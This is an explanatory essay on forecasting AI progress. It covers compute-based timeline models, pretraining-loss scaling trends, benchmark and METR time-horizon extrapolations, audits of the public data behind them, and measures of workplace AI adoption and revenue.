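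Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that AGI would arrive as early as many forecasters now expect. One reason, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out in an early critique, is that she used fixed numbers instead of ranges for the halving times for chip prices and algorithms. Another early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, argued that the model was complicated but depended on only one or two inputs. He mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, which has held so far, but he also mentioned in passing that the estimate of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper.

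The newer figure of three times a year isn't fixed either. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, a new design saves only 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If that is common, part of the measured algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute, and a shortage of chips would slow both. Multiplying the two rates as if they were independent would then give too early a date. Algorithmic progress also means that laws that regulate only models above a fixed amount of training compute will miss increasingly capable models.

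### The objection to the compute requirement

Many critics thought the weak part of the model was its estimate of the training compute required. A brain and a neural network may need very different amounts of computation to reach the same ability, and nobody knows the ratio. In the evolution anchor, for example, nearly all the computation came from nematodes, and we can learn little about training an AI from the nervous systems of tiny worms. If none of the anchors is closely related to the true requirement, averaging them won't help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and also expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation obsolete.

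Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the anchors mattered less than they seemed to. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so the average is close to the most plausible anchor, a human brain that plans over hours or days. Using that anchor alone barely changes the forecast. The formula partly supports him. With growth of 10.7 times a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about a year, whereas an error in the growth rate affects every year of the forecast.

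This reply works for errors of one or two orders of magnitude. If the true requirement is six orders of magnitude higher than Cotra's estimate, AGI arrives almost six years later even at the fast rate, and almost eleven years later at the slow one. The extremes cancel, but that shows only that her average is close to her central guess, which could still be wrong. Crox's result of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but AGI hasn't arrived, so the date is unconfirmed, and those forecasters could be making the same mistake about the requirement.

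Alexander sees no new approach so far that would break the model. He thinks the reasoning models of 2024, which use more compute while answering, are too small a change to do so. Others count them as the sort of shift Yudkowsky predicted, since a model can now improve a great deal without a larger training run. Yudkowsky's other argument holds up better. He argued that if deep learning had needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably have found something faster before then. On that view, Cotra's date was too late however much training compute was required.

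### Scaling laws and the 2026 fall in pretraining loss

Compute forecasts depend on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's compute to its loss and are fitted to past training runs. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text during pretraining, when it learns from a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of this probability. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all tokens in a test set. At a loss of 0.7, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 50%.

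A common form of the law is

L(C) = L₀ + k × C⁻ᵇ

where C is effective compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, and k and b are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the distance to the floor. If that percentage is 10, a distance of 0.50 shrinks by 0.05 after the first tenfold increase and by 0.045 after the next. So if effective compute grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall a little less each year.

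OpenAI's loss, by contrast, began falling faster in February 2026. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published its internal measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed loss as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and use a fixed test set from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The exact ratio depends on the fit, and a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten.

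This doesn't refute scaling laws, because they relate loss to compute, while OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs. Without that chart, we can only calculate how fast effective compute would have to grow to explain the break. For the loss to fall seven times as fast along an unchanged curve, effective compute has to gain at least seven times as many orders of magnitude each year. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to start growing ten-million-fold a year, which is absurd. But if it had been growing only 1.4 times a year, it would have to start growing about tenfold, in line with the industry-wide trend.

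The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes something close to the second case. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Brockman described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. OpenAI's loss was certainly flat for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anthropic published its own curve in December, and according to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. So catching up probably explains much of the break in OpenAI's curve, but perhaps not all of it.

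The way the data was measured could also explain some of the break. Mowshowitz reports concerns that OpenAI's test set is small and that its newer models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average per token. He doubts that these problems explain the shape of the curve.

The old and new rates give very different forecasts. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate and 2.7 years at the old one. If OpenAI was catching up, neither rate is a good guide to the next few years, because the new rate includes a one-time gain and the old rate includes two years of unusually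 slow progress.

Even a correct forecast of loss would leave out much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as frontier capability (the 95% interval is 35% to 75%).

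Forecasting capability from loss can underestimate or overestimate progress. Between 2023 and late 2025, a forecaster who relied on OpenAI's loss alone would have missed most of the company's progress. In 2026, the same forecaster would have expected a sharp break in capability to match the one in loss, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows one at that time. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use longer answers, so test scores can rise while loss hardly changes, or loss can fall while scores hardly change.

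The formula would have a more basic problem if AI were doing the research and the growth rate kept rising as a result. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She bases this on a METR investigation in which she took no part. Anthropic defines the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with the speedup plausibly due to AI rather than extra compute. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In the six-order example, if algorithmic efficiency starts by tripling each year and its yearly gain in orders of magnitude then doubles every year,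 the gap closes in a little over three years instead of 5.3, with physical compute growing at the same rate as before.

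## Forecasting benchmark scores and task time horizons

A forecaster can also leave compute and loss aside and extend the trend in test results directly. This requires no theory of why models improve, and almost every new model adds scores. But the trend can break while AI keeps improving at the same rate, because models run out of hard questions and organisations correct or replace their tests.

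### The procedure

1. Choose a measure with room to rise. If the best model already scores 95%, the test can't register another year of progress, and if every model scores zero there is no trend to extend.
2. Transform the score so that steady progress becomes a straight line. Percentages usually need log-odds (explained below), and quantities with no upper limit, such as time horizons, need a logarithm.
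3. Choose the window, meaning how far back the data go. A long window averages out noise but mixes in older trends that may have ended.
4. Fit a line, extend it to the date of interest and convert the result back to the original units.
5. Add error for noise in the scores, for the uncertain slope and for the chance that the trend will change.
6. Test the method on past data. Pick an earlier date, use only the scores that were public by then, and compare the forecast with what followed.

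A percentage can't rise above 100, so a straight line through percentage scores must fail eventually. Scores on most tests follow an S-shaped curve over time, with slow growth at first, then a steep climb, then slow growth again as few unsolved questions remain. Taking the log-odds of a score p straightens this curve:

L = ln( p ÷ (1 − p) )

L is 0 at a score of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. On this scale, going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated this in early 2025, when he forecast that test scores would rise more slowly than they did.

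### A worked example with FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. A typical one takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The best score was 2.0% near the end of 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. The calculation for the end of September 2026, nine months later, is as follows:

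- log-odds at the end of 2024: ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.89
- log-odds at the end of 2025: ln(0.407 ÷ 0.593) = −0.38
- gain per year: 3.52
- log-odds nine months later: −0.38 + 0.75 × 3.52 = 2.26, which is a score of about 91%

Todd gives the actual figure as 94% by September 2026. A straight line in percentage points would have given about 70%.

The high apparent accuracy of the log-odds forecast depends on the starting point. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a much higher score for its model o3, so Epoch AI lists two values for the end of that year, 2.0% before o3 and 24% after it.

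| Starting score, end of 2024 | Line drawn in | Forecast for end of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0% | log-odds | 91% |
| 2.0% | percentage points | 70% |
| 24% (o3) | log-odds | 55% |
| 24% (o3) | percentage points | 53% |

Someone making this forecast in January 2026 would have known both starting scores and had no decisive reason to prefer the lower one, so a fair forecast would have ranged from about 55% to above 90%. The example was also chosen after the answer was known, so one good match is weak evidence of how well log-odds lines forecast in general.

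Even the 2.0% is imprecise, because on a test of a few hundred problems it is only a handful of right answers. With a starting score of 1% the same method gives 94%, and with 4% it gives 85%. Small errors in very low scores become large errors in log-odds, which is a good reason not to start a trend line there.

### Changed versions and contaminated tests

The 91% and the 94% also refer to different versions of the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The full audit found errors in 42%. On 12 June Epoch AI released version 2, which has 135 corrected problems and 12 fewer in total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models rank in a similar order on the new version but all score higher. The 40.7% comes from version 1 and the 94% from version 2.

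As a rough correction, suppose that 40% of the version 1 problems had errors that made credit impossible. A model that scored 2.0% then solved 3.3% of the sound problems, and one that scored 40.7% solved 68% of them. A log-odds line through these two corrected values gives 98% for September 2026. On that assumption, the actual 94% was slightly below the trend, and the original forecast came close partly because two errors cancelled out.

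Epoch AI also gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025, because more of them were hitting the limit, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Some of the rise during 2025 may come from this larger budget. OpenAI's own test of o3 used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI's used 290, and OpenAI may also have used better supporting software or more computing power. So each of the three scores in the example came from a somewhat different test.

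Two scores on version 2 allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of problems in June, and the best score was 94% by September, a gain of roughly 3 log-odds units a year. That is not far from the 3.5 measured during 2025. The comparison covers only about three months near the top of the scale, but it is better evidence of steady progress than the match between 91% and 94%.

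A separate problem is contamination, in which test questions or their answers get into a model's training data and raise its scores without any gain in ability. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about the arrangement.

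Epoch AI can check for contamination because it keeps some problems from OpenAI. On Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems the company could see and 10 of the 20 it couldn't, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Contamination would have produced the opposite pattern. The two sets are small and may differ in difficulty, so the result doesn't rule out a modest effect from contamination.

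Contamination distorts a forecast more if it grows from one model to the next than if it stays constant. If leaked answers raise every model's log-odds by the same amount, the scores are too high but the slope is still right. If each new model trained on more of the test than the last, the slope is too steep and the forecast gets worse every year.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is informative for only a year or two, between the first models that score above zero and the first that score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins many short series into a long one. It assumes that each model m has a single capability C and that each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, related by

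score(m, b) = σ( α_b × (C_m − D_b) )

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a percentage. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 50%, one at 3.05 scores 75% and one at 3.6 scores 90%.

The equation also shows why log-odds suit a single benchmark. The log-odds of the score equal α × (C − D), so if capability grows by a constant amount each year, the log-odds do too. But their growth rate depends on α, which differs between benchmarks, so a forecaster can't apply one benchmark's rate to another. The gains during 2025 show this. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI, and the last column is calculated from them.

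| Benchmark | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Gain in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2.0%, or 24% with o3 | 40.7% | 3.5, or 0.8 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 82% | 2.1 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 72.6% | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 80.9% | 1.2, or 0.5 |

The method works because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the paper sets both using an older benchmark called WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The frontier rises by an estimated 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

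The paper also tests the method on past data. A line fitted to the scores available in September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived at that point. The paper uses that date because it was the hardest test for the method. When the method is fitted to the whole period, it shows progress speeding up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. In simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in speed within two or three months, but on average it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. A new bend in the curve is therefore a reason for forecasters to look for other evidence.

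A single number can't represent every ability. Claude models did better on coding than their overall capability implied and worse on a test that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are also uncertain and probably too high, since few models have scored well on them yet.

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it reports in different units and updates as new scores come in. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its 11 November newsletter, it reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the 169 of the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months.

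Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to reading such charts as measurements of speed. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heat anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that one point on a capability index is the same amount of ability everywhere on the index. Stretching the top of the scale would turn a straight line into an accelerating curve that fits the data equally well. This is a strong objection to claims that AI progress has doubled in speed. It matters less for predicting next year's score on the same index, because the forecaster needs only a stable relationship between the index and time, and past data can test that.

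### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses units that people already understand. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. They collected tasks in software engineering and AI research, from very short ones to projects of many hours.
2. They paid people with relevant expertise to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded, or an estimate where nobody did.
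3. They had each AI model attempt the same tasks.
4. For each model they fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length, and found the length at which the curve passes 50%.

The fitted curve has the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ ( 1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ )

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends to anyone deciding how much work to hand over without review. It comes from the same curve, and in this example it is one hour.

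The method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, while outside that range the assumption held fairly well. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had already passed this range by March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour, so the easier progress within it can't explain the rapid growth since then.

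### Choosing the window for the time-horizon trend

In March 2025, the long-run trend was for time horizons to double about every seven months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about 7 hours by November 2026. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), instead reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

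The seven-month doubling time was an average over several years, and Kwa and colleagues identified a possible speed-up in 2024 to a doubling every four months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table applies each rate to a one-hour horizon in March 2025.

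| Window for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-run average | 7 months | 7 hours |
| 2024, ryan_greenblatt's estimate | 185 days | 10 hours |
| First part of 2025 | 135 days | 23 hours |
| 2024, Kwa and colleagues' estimate | 4 months | 32 hours |

The shorter windows gave the closest forecasts, but nobody in March 2025 could have known that the faster growth would last. The 135-day estimate did not exist yet, and the two estimates for 2024 differ by about two months. The sensible forecast would have been a range from 7 to 32 hours, with the choice within it depending on whether the forecaster thought reasoning models had permanently changed the trend.

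The latest doubling time doesn't exactly fit the latest level. Doubling every 3.6 months for 20 months would turn one hour into 47 hours, but growth from one hour to 27 implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months. Growth may have sped up again during the period, or the newer tasks may give somewhat different readings from the old ones. Starting from 27 hours, the horizon in November 2027 would be about 90 hours if it doubled every seven months, 195 hours if every 4.2 months and 270 hours if every 3.6 months.

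Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how she handled the same choice. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. The Opus 4.6 result was weaker evidence of faster growth than it seemed, because the true value could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November is near her original median, although METR measured it on different tasks.

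The capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives another way to forecast time horizons. Among models with both measures, the paper finds that

time horizon in minutes = exp( 3.69 × C − 4.58 )

fits well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which is a doubling roughly every four months. Counting back along the trend from its projected 4.4 units in October 2028 gives about 3.35 units in November 2026 and a horizon of about 40 hours. METR's 27 hours is lower but of the same order. Small errors grow quickly in this formula, since 0.1 units too many makes the horizon 45% too long.

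### When the task suite runs out

A time horizon has no upper limit, but it is estimated from tasks of limited length. METR (2026) said in its February progress report that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. A month earlier, it had released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and warned that the suite contained few tasks the newest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). Once a model succeeds on nearly every task, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond most of the data.

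Estimates of time horizons have become less certain. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 4.9 hours with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so the top is about four times the bottom. For Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the top was more than twelve times the bottom. Cotra adds that METR has fewer very long tasks than shorter ones and more often has to estimate how long the very long ones take people.

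Small choices in the analysis also matter more when models can solve nearly all the tasks in the suite. METR (2026) reports in a March note that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. Such an error makes the trend too steep as well as too high, because it inflates the newest points most.

Errors in the human times are usually less harmful to the trend. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by redoing the analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts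 raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Even the factor of 2.3 is a modest problem for a date forecast. It equals 1.2 doublings, which take a little over four months at the latest rate and about eight months at the old one. ErnestScribbler names one bias he couldn't test that could change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the newest models' horizons would be too low compared with those of older models.

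METR's November update solved the immediate problem by adding longer tasks, which raised the ceiling. But it also created another break in the series, as FrontierMath's new version did.

### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. His sample of 62 systems is not a complete list of releases. It includes 27 closed models, which only their developers can run, and 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only seven systems have both a training compute estimate and a METR 50% horizon, because the available data differ between the two groups. All 35 open-weight models have a compute estimate, but none has a horizon. Of the closed models, 26 have a horizon, but 19 of those have no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample.

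Anyone converting the previous section's compute forecasts into time horizons therefore has only seven data points, none from 2026. They aren't a random sample, because developers choose what to disclose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly had enough data on only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama, when it estimated how fast algorithms improve. Its central estimate was a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, but results across the three families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

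Costa also compared two versions of METR's suite, using the seven systems that METR had measured on both. (The seven systems with compute estimates were selected on a different criterion.) Each doubling on version 1.0 corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Someone who combined old and new readings without adjusting them could mistake part of this difference for faster progress. On the central estimate, a seven-month doubling time on the old version becomes 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the models.

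The right adjustment can depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The two tests differed by a roughly constant amount in log-odds but not in percentage points, so a forecaster could join them with a simple shift only on the log-odds scale. With so few systems, Costa could reliably detect only slope differences of about 25% or more. He calculates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, far more than anyone usually retests.

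METR's Time Horizon 1.1 supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). Those results share tasks, software and statistical methods, so a mistake in any of these could affect all of them. The narrow error band around a fitted line doesn't account for such shared errors.

Costa still thinks that forecasts with dates can be useful if forecasters state what they measured. A forecast of a benchmark score should state the version of the test, the model's tools and computing budget, and how scores are adjusted between versions. It should also include a test on past data, with the test's design fixed in advance. The FrontierMath example would not have met the first three of these requirements.

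### Tests and ordinary work

An accurate forecast of time horizons may be a poor guide to what AI can do at work. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, and developers can train models on similar tasks through reinforcement learning. Work that depends on judgement is harder to train for. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

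*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, horizons estimated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from converting scores to horizons, which extends a formula beyond the models used to fit it. The companies may also count success or human time differently from METR. But conversion errors as large as the one above (40 hours against 27) would explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

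If horizons in real work doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would put real work a year and a half behind the benchmark. Naam finds that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated, which would mean the delay is getting longer.

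## Forecasting adoption, revenue and economic effects

Adoption needs its own forecast because a model's capability doesn't determine how many people will use it, or for how much of their work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes a US survey in which at least a fifth of workers used generative AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks. In most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half did. Economists' estimates of each job's "exposure", meaning how much of its work AI could affect, explained only about half of the variation in use across workers.

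### What comes between capability and use

AI saves time only if people can check its work quickly enough. Suppose a task takes an employee H hours, AI succeeds at it with probability p, and checking the attempt takes c hours. If the employee redoes the whole task after each failure, the task takes on average

c + (1 − p) × H

hours with AI, which is an improvement only if c is less than p × H. For a four-hour task at which AI succeeds half the time, one hour of checking brings the average down to three hours, but two and a half hours of checking pushes it up to four and a half. So a model with a four-hour time horizon could help one office and slow down another. The formula leaves out the price of running the model and the harm from mistakes that the check misses.

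Regulation and liability often affect adoption through c. If a doctor or an engineer has to sign off on the result and is liable for mistakes, checking time can't fall to zero, however good the model gets. In some fields, a regulator must also approve a system before anyone may use it.

Larger gains usually require employers to reorganise work. If AI writes a program in a tenth of the time but testing and approval take as long as before, customers get the program only slightly sooner. Most workers still use AI for parts of their existing jobs. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) lists searching for information (37%), writing (32%) and generating ideas (32%) as the most common uses. Employers are also at an early stage of adopting AI. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that 34% of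 firms surveyed in the central United States in May said only a small share of their employees used AI tools regularly.

### The logistic adoption curve

The adoption of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, as benchmark scores do, and levels off when few potential users remain. The usual formula for this is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − t₀)))

A(t) is the level of adoption at time t, and K is the ceiling it approaches. Adoption reaches half the ceiling at the midpoint t₀, which is also when it grows fastest. The rate r sets how steep the curve is. Far below the ceiling, adoption multiplies by about eʳ a year, so an r of 0.3 means yearly growth of roughly 35%. If the ceiling is 100%, the log-odds of adoption rise by r each year.

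As an example, take the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gives 4.1% for November 2024, and Todd gives 5.7% for the end of 2025. With a ceiling of 100%, the forecast for the end of 2030 is as follows:

- log-odds in November 2024: ln(0.041 ÷ 0.959) = −3.15
- log-odds at the end of 2025: ln(0.057 ÷ 0.943) = −2.81
- gain per year, given 13 months between them: 0.32
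- log-odds five years later: −2.81 + 5 × 0.32 = −1.21, which is a share of about 23%

A straight line through the same two percentages gives about 13%. The median expert on the institute's LEAP panel forecast 18% for 2030, and the median member of the public 10%. Experts disagreed widely, and a quarter expected more than 30%, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*.

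### Checking the work-hours figures

Both percentages come from the same quarterly survey of American adults aged 18 to 64. Workers report how many days they used generative AI in the previous week and for how long, choosing a range such as "1 to 4 hours". The ranges imply a lowest and a highest possible number of assisted hours, and the published figure is the midpoint (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*). These limits are far apart, at 1% and 7% of all work hours for late 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*). The trend is more reliable than the level, as long as the true value stays at about the same place between the limits.

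The two figures measure the same thing, but the second probably has the wrong date. The training company AI CERTs reports the 5.7% alongside other results for August 2025, and the researchers published their 2025 update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, on 13 November, before the year ended. If the share reached 5.7% in nine months rather than 13 months, the logistic forecast for the end of 2030 rises from 23% to about 41%.

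Newer data bring the estimate back down. The share was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. A logistic curve from 4.1% to 6.3% gives about 21% for the end of 2030, and a straight line gives 13%. The original example was close to these values only because growth slowed, or appeared to slow, after August 2025. Quarterly readings are noisy, at least for single occupations. In computing and mathematical jobs, the share fell from 11.9% to 9.7% during 2025, then rose to 15.1% by the second quarter of 2026.

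A forecaster also has to use one version of the data throughout. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) originally put the 2024 share between 1.3% and 5.4%, with a midpoint of about 3.4%. The researchers later changed the order of the survey questions and revised the 2024 results. Combining the old 3.4% with the new 5.7% for August 2025 gives a logistic forecast of about 75% for 2030. The revision to 4.1% for 2024 also makes the LEAP experts' forecast of 4% for 2025 look like a forecast of no growth, when it was a forecast of doubling from the 2% starting value for September 2024 given in Manifold's copy of the question.

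The ceiling is harder to estimate than the rate, because curves with very different ceilings look alike at the start. The table shows three such curves, each fitted to the 4.1% and 6.3% figures.

| Assumed ceiling | End of 2030 | End of 2040 | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% of work hours | 17% | 29% | 2030 |
| 50% of work hours | 19% | 47% | 2032 |
| 100% of work hours | 21% | 85% | 2035 |

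The choice of ceiling barely affects the forecast for 2030 but affects the one for 2040 more than anything else does, and two early data points aren't enough to determine it. The measure may also be less useful by 2040, because it counts only the time a worker spends actively using AI. If a worker gives an agent a five-minute instruction and it then works unattended all afternoon, the measure rises by five minutes.

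### Other measures of adoption

Headlines about "AI adoption" in the United States can refer to any of the following, which differ more than twentyfold.

| Measure | Date | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees who use AI at work at all | February 2026 | 50% | Tom's Hardware |
| Workers who used generative AI for work last week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% | The FRED Blog |
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | September 2026 | 23.8% | Worklytics |
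| Employees who use AI every day | May 2026 | 15% | Worklytics |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | The FRED Blog |

The 50% figure comes from a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The software company Worklytics collected the figures for firms and daily users from the Census Bureau and Gallup.

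Data on AI adoption by firms has a break in late 2025, when the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until October, it asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and from November it asked about "any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) shows that measured adoption immediately jumped from about 10% to 17%, so the new wording accounted for about half of the apparent rise from 10% to 23.8% within a year. The old wording also caused most of the gap between adoption by workers and by their employers, which had puzzled some economists who took the low numbers as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through firms.

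### Reading revenue figures

Revenue has the advantage of being money that customers have actually paid. However, AI companies usually publicise annualised revenue, or run rate, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year. Often it is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, as KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* explains. OpenAI's figure of almost $50 billion for September 2026 therefore means it earned about $4 billion that month.

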